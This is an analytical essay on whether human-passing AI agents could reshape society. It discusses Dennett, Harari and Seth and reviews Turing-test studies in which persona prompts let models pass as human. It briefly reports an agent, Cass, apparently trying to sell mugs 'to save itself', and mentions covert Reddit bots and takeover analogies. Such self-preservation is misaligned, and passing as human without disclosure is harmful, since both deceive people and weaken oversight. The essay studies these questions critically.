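# Whether AI systems could blend into human society and reshape it from within

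## The argument and the ideas it relies on

Most warnings about advanced artificial intelligence (AI) concern a loss of control, in which a system or its owners seize power or cause a catastrophe. A smaller body of writing describes a slower process, in which AI systems that talk and behave like people become correspondents, colleagues and companions, and in time institutions, habits and even the idea of who counts as human change around them. The philosopher Daniel Dennett, the historian Yuval Noah Harari and the neuroscientist Anil Seth have each put forward a version of this worry, though their versions differ more than their shared alarm suggests.

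One small business illustrates how AI systems can take a place in social life. In 2025 the journalist Evan Ratliff founded HurumoAI, a start-up where all his colleagues were AI agents, which act and communicate over time with some independence, whereas a simple chatbot answers single requests. As Ratliff recounts in Scientific American's *What happens when you let AI agents run an entire start-up*, the agents sent e-mail, made phone calls and set up their own profiles on LinkedIn, the professional network. LinkedIn forbids automated accounts and soon banned all of them except that of the chief executive, "Kyle", which posted in the style of a start-up influencer and gathered over 300 connections. Ratliff thinks that most of these connections knew Kyle was an AI, "but not all". LinkedIn's marketing department then invited Kyle to speak by video to more than 500 of its staff, and the next day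 LinkedIn banned the account.

Nothing much came of Kyle's career. For agents like it to change humanity, a good deal more has to be true:

1. AI can pass as human, meaning that the people who deal with it take it for a human, or people accept it in human roles without its passing.
2. Such agents become numerous and well placed.
3. Their presence changes norms, relationships and institutions.
4. It changes who or what people count as human, or as a person.
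5. The change is grave, meets too little resistance and is hard to undo.

These claims need different kinds of evidence. Researchers can test the first directly and make progress on the second by counting. The third is a causal claim, so testing it requires some comparison with what would have happened otherwise. The fourth can be false even if the third is true. The telephone, for example, altered relationships a great deal without changing what the word "human" means. The fifth combines several separate claims, since a grave change might still provoke plenty of resistance. Someone who dropped the fourth claim could still reach a frightening conclusion about democracy or trust, but could no longer say that AI had changed what humanity is.

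### Undisclosed and disclosed agents

Premise 1 contains an "or" that is easy to miss. An undisclosed agent is an artificial agent whose human contacts do not know that it is a machine. A disclosed agent is one that people know to be a machine and still deal with socially. Strictly speaking, an agent can be disclosed to some contacts and not to others. Kyle, for example, was disclosed to most of its connections and undisclosed to the rest.

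Researchers at the University of Zurich provided a clear case of undisclosed AI participation on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where nearly 4 million users debate contentious topics. Their bots left more than 1,700 comments under invented identities, including that of a male rape victim who played down his trauma, according to Live Science's *AI researchers ran a secret experiment on Reddit users*. The researchers later apologised for breaking the forum's rule against AI-generated comments but maintained that the importance of the subject justified it, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). A victim's testimony carries weight in a debate because somebody lived through the events, and readers would presumably have given this testimony none if they had known it was invented.

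An AI agent can unsettle coworkers even when they know it is an AI. *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'* (Terry, 2026) describes an AI "teammate" that a large technology company deployed across several teams. The agent was persistent and acted without waiting for a user to ask. It disrupted the unspoken rules by which people worked together, and staff had to negotiate how to relate to it and how far to trust it. This is a qualitative study of a single company, so it shows that such disruption occurs but gives little evidence of how often.

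Managers scrutinise AI "employees" less than they scrutinise AI tools, according to research described in SUCCESS's *Why Treating AI Like an Employee Backfires at Work* (2026). If that holds up, a job title is enough to loosen supervision without any deception. Dunham (2026) notes in *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee* that more companies now put agents on the organisation chart.

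The argument can therefore apply to disclosed or undisclosed agents, but the two need different remedies. An effective label ends the deception by disclosing the agent, but it doesn't help when a manager has stopped checking a disclosed agent's work.

### Dennett and counterfeit people

In *The Atlantic* in 2023, Dennett compared AIs made to pass for real people to counterfeit money, and called them counterfeit people. Societies have long treated counterfeiting money as a very serious crime, sometimes punishable by death, because it undermines the trust they depend on. Dennett argued that AI now lets anyone make counterfeit people, which he described as "the most dangerous artifacts in human history" in the passages that Daily Nous' *Dennett on AI* reproduces. He wanted the law to forbid both making them and passing them along.

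The essay is short and crowded. The philosopher John Danaher, on his blog Philosophical Disquisitions, rebuilds it as a sequence:

- Counterfeit people exploit a natural inclination to trust whatever shows human characteristics.
- Suspicion spreads, because nobody can any longer assume that a real person is at the other end.
- The companies and other powerful bodies that control the technology use the trust that remains to manipulate opinion.
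- Sorting the real from the fake becomes so tiring that people switch off and turn passive.
- Democracy, which depends on informed and active citizens, fails.

Dennett thus predicts either misplaced trust or a collapse of trust. Both would be bad for a democracy, so his conclusion doesn't depend on which one occurs. This also makes the conclusion harder to test, because almost any change in public trust could count as evidence for it.

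Dennett asserts the first premise in the version about passing as human. He also asserts the second, adding that counterfeit people, unlike nuclear bombs, can reproduce. He applies the third to public life and says little about private relationships. He leaves out the fourth, and his analogy hardly leaves room for it, because a banknote is counterfeit only while people agree on what a real one is. He fears that fakes will be accepted as people, and he assumes that the meaning of "person" will not change. He wavers on the fifth, writing that it "may well be too late already", yet he thinks that law and technical marking could still help.

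His picture of democracy has also been criticized. Schliesser (2023), in *Counterfeit digital persons*, denies that liberal democracy depends on informed consent. He argues that large societies have never had it and rely instead on parties, a press, interest groups and civil servants to correct for what voters don't know. Powerful people have also long controlled public attention. These points somewhat weaken the inference from confused citizens to a failed democracy, but they leave open whether those institutions would work as well if counterfeit people filled them.

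### The intentional stance

The first step in Dennett's argument comes from his own philosophy of mind. To take the intentional stance towards a thing is to predict and explain its behaviour by treating it as having beliefs, desires and reasons. Someone playing against a chess computer, for example, does better to ask what the program is trying to do than to trace currents through its circuits. Schliesser distinguishes the deliberate use of the stance as a method, which is open to scientists and economists, from its everyday use, in which people adopt it constantly without deciding to and tend to assume that the thing in front of them is a person.

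Dennett thought the stance "easy to invoke and almost impossible to resist, even for experts". Part of the reasoning is evolutionary. Attributing minds to other humans is nearly always useful, so natural selection may well have favoured the habit. Very crude cues trigger it, such as a robot's rudimentary eyes following a visitor around the room. Speech is a much stronger cue. As Troy (2026) points out in *The AI Consciousness Trap with Dr. Anil Seth*, throughout history anything that spoke fluently about its thoughts and feelings had a human behind it, so people have had no practice in doubting that a fluent speaker has a mind.

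Two anecdotes support the phrase "even for experts". A Google engineer convinced himself that the company's chatbot was sentient. In April 2026 the biologist Richard Dawkins published an account of three days of conversation with Claude, Anthropic's AI model. The course notes *Two replies to Dawkins on AI consciousness* record that when Claude said it did not know whether there was something it was like to be Claude, Dawkins answered that it might not know it was conscious, "but you bloody well are". Two cases do not establish that resistance is almost impossible, and Dawkins had an argument, whatever its merits, that a system that comes through rich enough questioning has earned the benefit of the doubt. Both men also knew they were talking to a machine, so their cases are evidence about disclosed agents, which Dennett mostly ignores in his essay.

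People can also read a mind into something without treating it as a person. Schliesser observes that people have regularly treated animals, and other people, as mere instruments, so the tendency to grant personhood can become very weak. At his start-up, Ratliff gave his agents orders, argued with them and learned to discount what they told him, all of which requires the intentional stance. Yet he remarked that running the company was easier in one respect, because "you don't have to care how you treat them".

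Some readers accused Dennett of inconsistency. He had long held that if treating a system as a believer works well enough, the system really does have beliefs, so they asked why a chatbot that people can usefully treat this way should count as counterfeit. One contributor to the Daily Nous discussion replied that treating a system as a believer works to different degrees. It works thoroughly for humans and hardly at all for thermostats, while for chatbots it works a little but soon stops working. That reply was about the chatbots of 2023, and it weakens as the systems improve. A better reply, which Danaher also gives, is that Dennett never equated an intentional system, meaning one that can usefully be treated as a believer, with a person. Personhood may need sentience, or a sense of oneself as continuing through time. Danaher adds that even a perfect artificial person would leave much of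 the worry intact, because powerful people could create armies of them.

The accusation therefore fails, but the reply also weakens the wider argument. If taking the intentional stance towards something does not mean seeing it as a person, people's readiness to take that stance towards machines cannot establish premise 4 on its own.

### What the money analogy can bear

Schliesser doubts the history Dennett begins with, saying it is not obvious that counterfeit coins did society much damage. They hurt the sovereign, who paid salaries and collected taxes in the same currency and needed to control it. But they sometimes even helped trade when gold and silver were scarce. In his account, the death penalty for forgery disappeared as power passed from monarchs to parliaments in the nineteenth century, as one would expect if forgery had mainly been an offence against the ruler.

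A comment by Tim Worstall under Schliesser's essay distinguishes two kinds of counterfeiter. Some used base metal, which destroyed confidence in the coinage. Others used the proper metal but struck coins outside the royal mint, which cost the king his fee. Danaher wonders whether part of the alarm over counterfeit people resembles the king's objection to losing his fee. Early studies suggested that AI tools help less skilled workers most, so educated professionals, who make up most of those raising the alarm, stand to lose an advantage. He offers this as speculation and grants that it does not answer Dennett's other fears. Even if self-interest does explain part of the alarm, that is not evidence that the alarm is mistaken.

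Murphy (2025) recalls a different comparison from Dennett, who once remarked that a perfect imitation of a wine is exactly as good as the original if experts really cannot tell the two apart. Money differs from wine because a banknote's worth depends on who issued it, not just on its physical qualities. Dealings with people involve both kinds of value. Correct advice about a tax form is as good from a machine as from an accountant. But testimony, a promise or a signature on a petition has value because a particular person stands behind it, and each forgery makes the genuine ones less valuable.

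The analogy therefore holds despite Schliesser's history, but in fewer cases than Dennett claimed. It covers exchanges in which it matters that a human, or a certain number of humans, is actually taking part, and excludes disclosed agents because nobody mistakes them for humans.

### Harari's immigrants

Harari compares AIs to immigrants, which addresses what Dennett's comparison leaves out. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, he told leaders that their countries would soon face an immigration crisis in which the immigrants are millions of AIs that can travel at the speed of light and don't need visas. According to the transcript in Digital Watch's *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity* (2026), he first acknowledged the benefits, including AI doctors, teachers and even border guards. He then listed the usual complaints about immigrants, that they take jobs, change the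 culture and are politically disloyal. He was not sure these were true of all human immigrants, but he was sure they would be true of AIs, whose loyalty would probably lie with a company or government in China or the United States.

Harari's comparison of AIs to immigrants does not require AIs to pass for human. He does say that AI can lie and manipulate, but the comparison still works if a patient knows that her doctor is a machine. He therefore asserts premise 1 mainly in its second form, and premises 2 and 3 outright, though without figures. He is the only one of the three who makes premise 4 central, and he reaches it in two ways. First, he argues that humans have defined themselves by their ability to think in words, that machines are overtaking them at words, and that an identity built on that ability will collapse. Second, he expects states to come under pressure to recognise AIs as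 legal persons, entities that can hold rights and duties as companies do. He does not predict that people will come to see AIs as persons in the full sense, and he told the audience that "AIs are obviously not persons" because they lack a body and a mind.

On premise 5, he said that bots have functioned as persons on social media for at least a decade, and that in ten more years it will be too late to decide whether AIs may do the same in markets, courts and churches. His reason is competition between states. If the United States lets AIs run companies, and those companies invent financial devices that no human understands, another country must either admit them or cut itself off from the American financial system. This argument shows that the change would be hard to refuse, which is a weaker claim than that nobody can reverse it.

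Comparing AI systems to immigrants is misleading in at least one way. An immigrant is a separate person with her own interests, and her children may grow up as locals, whereas a thousand AI doctors may be copies of one product, which its maker can alter or withdraw overnight. This makes the worry about foreign loyalty stronger for AI systems than for people. It also means that a government could exclude the AI doctors without wronging a thousand individuals, provided the systems have no interests of their own.

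Irene Tracey, the neuroscientist who chaired the session, pressed Harari on identity, pointing out that machines have long outrun humans and people still enjoy the Olympics. He answered that thinking is different because humans base their identity on it. That may be so, but chess is also a form of thinking, and people still follow human champions even though computers have beaten the best players since the 1990s.

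### Seth against fake people

In October 2026 Seth returned to Dennett's theme. The occasion was Griffin, a video avatar which its maker, Tavus, presents as indistinguishable from a real person on a call. Seth's essay, Nautilus' *Creating Fake People is a Terrible Idea* (2026), predicts fraud, mental illness, the exploitation of lonely people and a declining collective ability to tell reality from fantasy. He thinks the result may be worse than the harm from social media. Some human-like behaviour in AI is hard to avoid, he allows, and may sometimes help. But he cannot think of one legitimate situation in which people should be unable to tell an avatar from a person. (The Zurich researchers evidently believed that they had found one.)

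Much of the essay is about how people came to think such products were a good idea. Seth describes a company's pitch at a conference in 2018. The pitch began with a plan to film long interviews with Holocaust survivors, who were dying of old age, so that German schoolchildren could keep asking them questions. It moved on to generated answers to questions the survivors had never heard, and then to avatars of dead fathers and dead children. Seth objects that nobody can know whether an invented answer is what the real person would have said, and that an avatar of a dead daughter seems likely to stop her parents from grieving and moving on.

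Those parents know that their daughter is dead, so a label on the screen would not spare them. Although the essay is about indistinguishable fakes, its most affecting harm comes from an agent that is disclosed as AI. Seth's *The Mythology Of Conscious AI* (2026) argues that consciousness more probably belongs to life than to computation, and that building AI that even seems conscious is a bad idea. Such AI can affect people who know exactly what it is, as it did Dawkins.

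In the October essay, Seth asserts the passing form of premise 1, premise 3, and the claim in premise 5 that the harm is grave. To support premise 2, he points to X, where AI-generated posts increasingly mix with human conversation. He expects people to leave if they can no longer tell whether a mind lies behind the words. His argument does not need premise 4 because, like Dennett, he is defending a line between real and fake people that he thinks is in the right place. It also does not need the damage to be permanent, since a harm can be bad enough to forbid even if society would eventually recover.

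### Deception, AI plans and drift

It is still unclear who or what would reshape society. There are three candidates, and the writers tend to switch between them without saying so.

People may use AI to deceive. Researchers made the Zurich bots to answer a research question, and Seth expects scammers to profit from avatars. Most of Dennett's essay is about this kind of deception, and he mainly suspects companies and governments. The AI in these cases doesn't have to want anything, and the natural response is to find and punish the people responsible.

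An AI may pursue a plan of its own. Harari implied this at Davos when he compared AI to the Anglo-Saxon mercenaries whom the British king Vortigern invited in to fight his enemies, and who then took the country for themselves. His comparison of AI to immigrants with foreign loyalties describes a different case, in which the AI serves a company or government overseas. Real examples are hard to classify. Human Resources Director's *An AI agent tried to sell mugs to save itself* (2026) describes Cass, an autonomous agent in an experiment by the mathematician and broadcaster Hannah Fry. The headline suggests a machine fighting for survival, but the magazine's diagnosis starts with bad incentives. If that diagnosis is right, Cass was responding to a situation that people had set up, and the episode is weak evidence that the AI had a plan of its own.

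Or the change may happen through drift, in which small steps add up to a result nobody intended. A company gives its agent a name and a job title to make it welcome, managers check its work a little less, and colleagues adjust their habits around it. Each step is reasonable or at least harmless. The hypothesis of gradual disempowerment is largely an account of drift, in which humans lose influence step by step as AI replaces their participation in the economy, culture and the state. Schliesser finds a similar pattern in Dennett's fears and compares it to a "road to serfdom", where decision-makers cause a loss of freedom that they did not intend but that a well-placed observer could have foreseen.

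Drift is the hardest of these causes to oppose, because there is no culprit to prosecute and no rogue system to switch off. It is also the hardest to demonstrate, because customs change all the time for other reasons. Schliesser warns that efforts to prevent deception could also cause drift. A society frightened enough of counterfeit people might accept constant identity checks and surveillance, and so lose the trust and openness it had hoped to protect.

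## Can people still tell an AI from a person?

An undisclosed AI agent can join social life only if it passes as human. The experiments below are mostly irrelevant to agents that disclose they are AI. Researchers usually study passing with some version of the Turing test, which the British mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950 as a practical substitute for asking whether machines can think. Critics have long objected that a machine could pass by surface mimicry. That objection is serious if the test is meant to detect thought, but it matters much less here, because someone who confides in a machine believing it is a person is mistaken whether or not it thinks.

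### One partner or two

In the three-party Turing test, a judge exchanges typed messages with two hidden partners, one human and one machine, and then says which is the human. In many later experiments, the judge talks to only one partner and decides whether it is a person or a program.

The test is harder for the machine when the judge also talks to a real person. A judge with one partner can only compare it with her own idea of how people chat, and real strangers online are often terse, dull or odd, so a mediocre program may get the benefit of the doubt. With two partners, she can ask both the same question and compare the answers. She also knows that exactly one of them is a machine, whereas a judge with one partner has to guess how common machines are in the experiment. Temtsin, Proudfoot and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Imitation Game According To Turing* that the three-party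 test also controls for the judge's tendency to humanise whatever she talks to. If she is inclined to see a mind behind any fluent text, that inclination favours both partners and shouldn't affect her verdict.

Scores from two-party and three-party tests also mean different things. In *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2024), Cameron Jones and Ben Bergen, cognitive scientists at UC San Diego, had each judge talk to one partner for five minutes. The judges took GPT-4, an OpenAI model, for a human 54% of the time. Temtsin and colleagues point out that the same judges recognised actual humans as human 67% of the time, so GPT-4 was still 13 points behind. In a three-party test, the judge chooses between the machine and a human, so the rates at which the two are judged human add up to 100%, and a machine exactly as convincing as the people it competes with scores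 50%.

### A machine that judges preferred to people

Jones and Bergen then ran the three-party version. They posted the results in 2025 and published them in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2026. According to UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, nearly 500 people took part, some of them undergraduates at the university and the rest paid participants from the online platform Prolific. Each judge held two conversations side by side on a split screen, knowing that one partner was a machine, and decided after five minutes which one it was. In a separate replication, the conversations lasted 15 minutes.

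The researchers gave the models a "persona" prompt, which told them to adopt a particular human character and writing style. With that prompt, judges chose OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time. They chose Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B 56% of the time, which made it statistically indistinguishable from the people it competed against. Without the persona, the rates fell to 36% for GPT-4.5 and 38% for LLaMa. Judges chose ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, 23% of the time, slightly more often than GPT-4o, a much more capable OpenAI model, at 21%.

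If judges had seen no difference between GPT-4.5 and the human participants, they would have guessed, and GPT-4.5 would have scored about 50%. Since it scored 73%, they must have seen some difference and mistaken it for a sign of humanity. Reversing all their verdicts would have made them right almost three times in four. In a sense, then, GPT-4.5 was still distinguishable from people, but it fitted the judges' expectations of a human stranger better than the actual humans did. Those expectations can change, and a judge who learned what a prompted model tends to sound like might do much better against the same prompt. She would have less of a pattern to learn with LLaMa, whose 56% was closer to chance.

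Turing predicted in 1950 that in about fifty years, an average judge would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes. Judges identified GPT-4.5 correctly 27% of the time, which is well below that limit, though the result came about 25 years later than he predicted.

The gap between 73% and 36% matters at least as much as the headline figure. Companies train commercial chatbots to be helpful assistants, and by default they write that way. Bergen suggested that the models can appear human-like but may lack "the ability to figure out what it would take". Someone who wants such a model to pass as human has to write instructions for it, so most passing is a case of people using AI to deceive. Jones called writing those instructions "relatively easy".

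A persona can also lower judges' expectations. In their 2024 test, Jones and Bergen had GPT-4 play a terse young person who didn't take the game very seriously, used slang and made occasional spelling mistakes. Temtsin and colleagues see a strong resemblance to Eugene Goostman, a chatbot whose developers presented it in 2014 as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy so that judges would forgive its gaps. The lowered expectations are a fair objection to using the test to measure intelligence, but they have less force against the claim that AI can pass as a person, since an impostor on a forum can choose a persona too.

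Ordinary life differs from the experiment in two ways that make an AI harder to detect. People online seldom know in advance that one of their correspondents is artificial, and they rarely have a real person to compare it with at the same time. Shared knowledge may make detection easier, however. The undergraduates did slightly better than the Prolific participants, possibly because the judge and human partner could quiz each other about campus life.

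### The test in Finnish

Those experiments used English and American participants, and the machines succeeded only when researchers wrote them an elaborate prompt. Segersven and Henttonen (2026) changed all three conditions in *Cultural Competence in Context*. In May 2026 they ran a three-party test in Finland, in Finnish, with ChatGPT 5.2, after preregistering their prediction that the machine would fail.

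They had good reasons for expecting this. Models are trained on far less Finnish than English. Everyday spoken Finnish differs markedly from the formal language, and the examples of it in public text may not be typical of how people talk. Finns are also among Europe's heaviest users of AI, so they have had practice recognising its style. In earlier imitation games between humans, even second-generation Finnish Somalis who had grown up in the country found it hard to pass as majority Finns.

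The participants came from a database at Tampere University, and 36 of the 66 who registered completed the experiment. Each played judge and human respondent at the same time, in different games. In each round, judges wrote a question, saw the two answers side by side, chose the one they thought was human, rated their confidence from 1 to 4 and gave a reason. After at least three rounds, they made a final choice. Games had no time limit and lasted between 30 and 100 minutes.

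The researchers described the experiment to ChatGPT 5.2 and asked it to suggest a prompt, rather than inventing a persona themselves. The model's prompt described a Finn aged 18 to 35 who types quickly on a phone, forgets details, sometimes dodges a question, and says "human" if anyone asks. It also ruled out lists, balanced analytical arguments, "continual friendly validation" and understanding everything too fast, which reads like a list of the habits by which people recognise a chatbot. Bergen's remark about what models cannot figure out was reasonable for the systems he tested, including GPT-4.5, which needed somebody to describe a convincing human to it. The remark looks dated now that ChatGPT 5.2 has written such a description on request.

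To score the judges, Segersven and Henttonen used the identification ratio, a standard measure in such games:

$$\text{IR} = \frac{\text{correct} - \text{incorrect}}{\text{correct} + \text{incorrect} + \text{undecided}}$$

A verdict with the lowest confidence rating counts as undecided, whichever partner the judge chose. The ratio is 1 if every judge is right, 0 if right and wrong verdicts balance, and −1 if every judge is wrong. Undecided verdicts enter only below the line, so they pull the result towards zero. Of the 36 final verdicts, 17 were correct, 16 incorrect and 3 undecided:

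$$\text{IR} = \frac{17 - 16}{17 + 16 + 3} = \frac{1}{36} \approx 0.03$$

The result was nearly the same for the 178 verdicts on single questions, of which 66 were correct, 70 incorrect and 42 undecided, for a ratio of −0.02. The machine passed by the criterion the researchers had set.

However, 36 games are too few to establish that the judges were merely guessing. The final scores had a standard deviation of 0.97, because nearly every judge scored either 1 or −1. Dividing by the square root of 36 gives a standard error of about 0.16, so the 95% confidence interval for the average score runs from roughly −0.30 to 0.36. If every judge made up her mind, the data fit any accuracy from 35% to 68% reasonably well.

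The criterion for passing makes this worse. A machine passed if the average did not differ significantly from zero, so a small study is easier to pass than a large one. With so few games, the judges would have had to be right about twice as often as wrong for the difference to be significant. Narrowing the margin of error to 0.1 in either direction would take around 360 games. The Finnish result does rule out the idea that ordinary Finns nearly always recognise a model writing in their own language, which many people would have assumed.

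The researchers told the model how long the human's answer was so that it could write about the same amount. They did this to keep an artefact of the set-up from giving the machine away, but they accept that it may have helped the model, and nobody knows by how much.

### What gave the machine away

The judges' written reasons are more informative than the overall score. Segersven and Henttonen sorted all 178 verdicts by the main clue behind each and calculated a ratio for each group.

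| Clue the judge relied on | Verdicts | Identification ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Language, such as slang, grammar and typing errors | 58 | −0.35 |
| A personal self, with memories, tastes and feelings | 73 | 0.14 |
| Known strengths and weaknesses of AI models | 24 | 0.29 |
| Sensory experience of the physical world | 14 | 0.00 |
| Consistency with earlier answers | 9 | −0.11 |

Colloquial Finnish often misled the judges. They mentioned it in 23 verdicts and took it as a sign of the human every time. They were right twice, wrong 15 times and undecided 6 times, a ratio of −0.57 (right minus wrong, divided by the total). In one exchange, a judge asked what advice the partners would give their ten-year-old selves. One replied in casual, slangy language not to worry about what others think. The other recommended taking up exercise earlier and buying Bitcoin on turning 18. The judge chose the first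 as the human because of a missing comma and a colloquial verb form.

In earlier games between people, language had been the most reliable clue, since a human outsider tends to stumble over local slang. The judges applied the same test to a language model, which has no trouble with slang but has other weaknesses. This mistake explains a good part of the model's success.

Judges did best when they drew on knowledge of what AI models can and can't do, although with only 24 verdicts the effect fell just short of statistical significance. Looking for a personal self helped a little, but judges who tried it were less confident in their final verdicts than those who did not. These comparisons are all tentative, because the two researchers at first disagreed about how to classify 39% of the verdicts and settled those cases by discussion.

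The zero for sensory experience is slightly surprising given an earlier test among rock climbers, which Segersven ran with the sociologist Ilkka Arminen and published in 2025. According to Segersven and Henttonen, the model had mastered climbing slang and facts but could not talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training. Climbers share a demanding physical experience and presumably know how a real climber would describe it. Finns in general share much less, and only 14 verdicts in the Finnish test relied on clues about sensory experience. It may therefore be harder for a machine to pass as a member of a close-knit group with a shared physical skill than as a member of a nation, but a single test of an older model is weak evidence for this.

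### A test the machine failed

Temtsin and colleagues got a very different result at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand. They ran 37 three-party games with no time limit, and all but one of the judges could tell which participant was GPT-4-Turbo, a model OpenAI released in 2023.

The Canterbury team also restored a part of Turing's design that most experimenters leave out. Turing introduced his game with a man who pretends to be a woman, then asked whether judges would be wrong as often when a machine took the man's place. To get that baseline, the team ran another 37 games with a man and a woman as the hidden partners. Judges identified the man in 16 of them (43%), no better than guessing. They identified the machine 97% of the time, so it clearly failed by Turing's standard.

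This sample is as small as the Finnish one, but it supports a firmer conclusion because the result is so far from chance. With 36 of 37 verdicts correct, the true rate is very probably above 85%. A few dozen games are enough to detect a large difference between human and machine, but not to show that there is no difference.

More time probably isn't the main reason these judges did so much better than the ones in San Diego. Temtsin and colleagues do emphasise time, and their games against the machine lasted 14 minutes on average. Only 4 of all 74 games ended within the five minutes that earlier experiments had allowed. But in their data, the length of a game did not predict whether the judge was right, and models with a persona also passed in Jones and Bergen's 15-minute conversations.

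The model and its prompt are more likely explanations. GPT-4-Turbo was older than GPT-4.5, and its prompt called for formal language with frequent grammatical errors, limited each answer to two sentences, and discouraged it from asking questions back, which is not how most students chat. Since a persona alone moved GPT-4.5 from 36% to 73%, an awkward prompt could hurt performance a lot. The judges also had an advantage because they and their human partners belonged to the same university, where the machine claimed to be a student too.

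Temtsin and colleagues drew the broad conclusion that claims of machines passing as human warrant neither optimism nor concern about the machines' effect on society. They added that rapid progress would make regular retesting necessary, and later tests have not supported their conclusion. Their experiment is still good evidence that one model with one prompt could not pass among students, but it is little evidence of what a newer model with a better prompt can do.

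### One minute on video

Typed messages hide a person's face and voice, but until recently a live video call was a reasonable way to check that somebody was real. On 1 October 2026, Tavus announced that Griffin, the avatar that provoked Seth's essay, was the first model to pass a "real-time, video Turing test". According to Tavus' *Griffin*, after a one-minute call 48% of participants thought they had talked to a real human, while no earlier system had exceeded 2%.

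Most talking avatars use a chain of programs. One transcribes what the caller says, a language model writes a reply, and others turn the reply into a voice and a face. Each handover adds delay and loses information, such as a hesitation or a raised eyebrow. Griffin combines these tasks in one system, which listens and watches while it talks. *Griffin, la IA que vuelve a poner el test de Turing* (Alvy, 2026) describes published clips in which the avatar interrupts people, handles a request to hold up a thumb, and says unprompted that somebody's jersey is ugly.

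The 48% is 26 people out of 54. Alvy also gives the figure for Tavus' previous system, which convinced 1 person out of 41. Even with such small groups, the difference is far too large to be due to chance. The exact rate is much less certain, since 26 out of 54 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 35% to 61%.

Tavus states that the participants took the call "not knowing what it was", which leaves unclear whether they knew the caller might be artificial. If Tavus had warned them, they would have spent the minute looking for glitches, and fooling almost half of them would be impressive. If they expected an ordinary call and were asked only afterwards whether the caller was artificial, then more than half became suspicious without prompting, which would be a much weaker result for Griffin.

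The headline claim also lacks a comparison score for real people. Each participant judged a single caller, so the 48% is hard to interpret without knowing how often people in the same situation judge a real person to be human. In Jones and Bergen's typed test with one partner, that figure was 67%. It is probably higher on video, and the 2% for the earlier system suggests that these participants did not accept just any face as human. If real people scored 95% on the same calls, Griffin would still be far behind.

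Tavus sells avatars, so it has an interest in the answer. Alvy would want to see the complete method and full recordings, and have a neutral team assess them, before even calling it an experiment. Seth, writing in Nautilus, qualified the claim with "supposedly". Some outside evidence comes from a video conversation benchmark by the chip maker NVIDIA. According to 杨 (2026), in *新AI模型Griffin-Lite在视频对话中的表现几可乱真*, a Chinese news report, the avatar came fairly close to recordings of real people on this benchmark, and its main remaining weakness was slow responses. But the benchmark grades behaviour, and an avatar that scores well might still fail to convince anyone. 杨 also reports that only a small number of trusted testers have access, because Tavus considers the avatar realistic enough to mislead people. For now, this also makes it difficult for others to run the missing comparison with humans.

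### Essays, voices and faces

Some people are very good at recognising AI text. Jenna Russell, Marzena Karpinska and Mohit Iyyer reported in 2025 that people who often use language models to write could tell human articles from generated ones with hardly any training. The majority vote of five such people was wrong on only one of 300 articles. They stayed accurate even when the researchers had a model paraphrase its text or make it sound more human.

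This is compatible with the failures in San Diego and Tampere. An article gives the reader hundreds of words to judge, while a chat message may give her only ten. A vote among five people also cancels out individual mistakes. Most importantly, the successful readers knew the patterns in the models' writing, such as frequently used words and overly neat structures. Knowledge of AI was also the most useful clue in the Finnish test. Using AI is apparently not enough to gain this knowledge. Of the people who registered in Finland, 83% used language models, though only 18% did so daily. Readers also have to keep updating this knowledge, because it concerns particular systems that companies keep replacing.

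Untrained listeners are only moderately good at detecting cloned voices. In a 2025 study in *Scientific Reports*, Sarah Barrington, Emily Cooper and Hany Farid played participants real recordings and AI copies of the same speakers. Listeners judged a clone and its original to be the same person about 80% of the time, and they recognised a generated voice as generated only about 60% of the time. The speakers were strangers to them, so it remains unclear whether a mother would do better with a clone of her son, which is the question that matters for telephone fraud.

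People can do worse than chance at spotting AI-generated faces, much as GPT-4.5's judges did. In a 2025 experiment by the psychologist Katie Gray and colleagues, people with typical face-recognition ability spotted only 31% of generated faces, while "super-recognisers", who have an exceptional memory for faces, spotted 41%. Five minutes of training on common flaws, such as odd hairlines or the wrong number of teeth, raised these figures to 51% and 64%. Still photographs are an easy case for AI because the face doesn't have to move or answer, but they are also what most people see of a stranger on LinkedIn.

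All these people worked without detection software or any credential to check. For text, voice and photographs of strangers, premise 1 holds well enough in the form that matters, which is that a person with no reason for suspicion and no special knowledge cannot count on noticing. The evidence is weaker for live video, where the best figure comes from a vendor and covers one minute.

### Weeks of acquaintance

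The longest conversation in any of these Turing tests lasted 100 minutes, and no experiment has had a judge come back on a later day. But the claim that AI could blend into society is about colleagues and friends, whom people know for months or years.

An AI could become easier to detect over time. Each conversation is another chance to contradict an earlier one, forget a sister's name, or reply at an hour when a person would normally be asleep. Shared history may also help, as the San Diego undergraduates' advantage suggests. Two people who have lived through the same events can test each other on things that appear in no training data, and they have more to ask about with every week they spend together.

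Longer contact could equally help an AI pass as a person. Judges in a Turing test are suspicious because the test requires it, whereas people who have corresponded pleasantly for a month have mostly stopped asking whether the other is real. In romance scams, human fraudsters have kept up invented identities for months using text and a few stolen photographs, and their victims often explained away the inconsistencies. The fraudsters had to remember their lies to many victims at once, which would be easier for an AI system with good records.

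Experiments on this would be hard to run honestly. Warning participants at the outset would put them on guard for weeks, but without a warning, researchers would be letting people grow attached to someone who doesn't exist. The Zurich bots on Reddit drew protests for a much milder deception.

Meeting in person remains the one check that no conversational system can pass just by talking well. The Loebner Prize, an annual chatbot contest last held in 2019, reserved its gold medal and $100,000 for a machine that could pass a "Total Turing Test", which requires a robot body as well as conversation. Temtsin and colleagues knew of no technology that could do it. An undisclosed AI agent can therefore be a pen friend or a remote colleague, but it must avoid meeting people in person.

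## How common AI systems are in places meant for people

Premise 2 is that artificial agents become numerous and well placed. People often support this with figures that don't measure it. For example, Fortune (2026) reported in August 2026 that bots made 61.9% of web requests, according to Cloudflare data. But bots include programs that fetch pages to index them or to answer a chatbot user's question, and these programs don't talk to anybody.

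Three other quantities are more relevant to Premise 2: the amount of text that AI has written, the number of automated accounts, and the number of artificial agents that hold a lasting role among people. These can vary independently. A manager who posts a chatbot's paragraphs under her own name adds to the AI text without adding an automated account. An account that reposts earthquake warnings is automated but may use no AI. Premise 2 is about the last of the three quantities, which researchers have measured least.

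### Text on the open web

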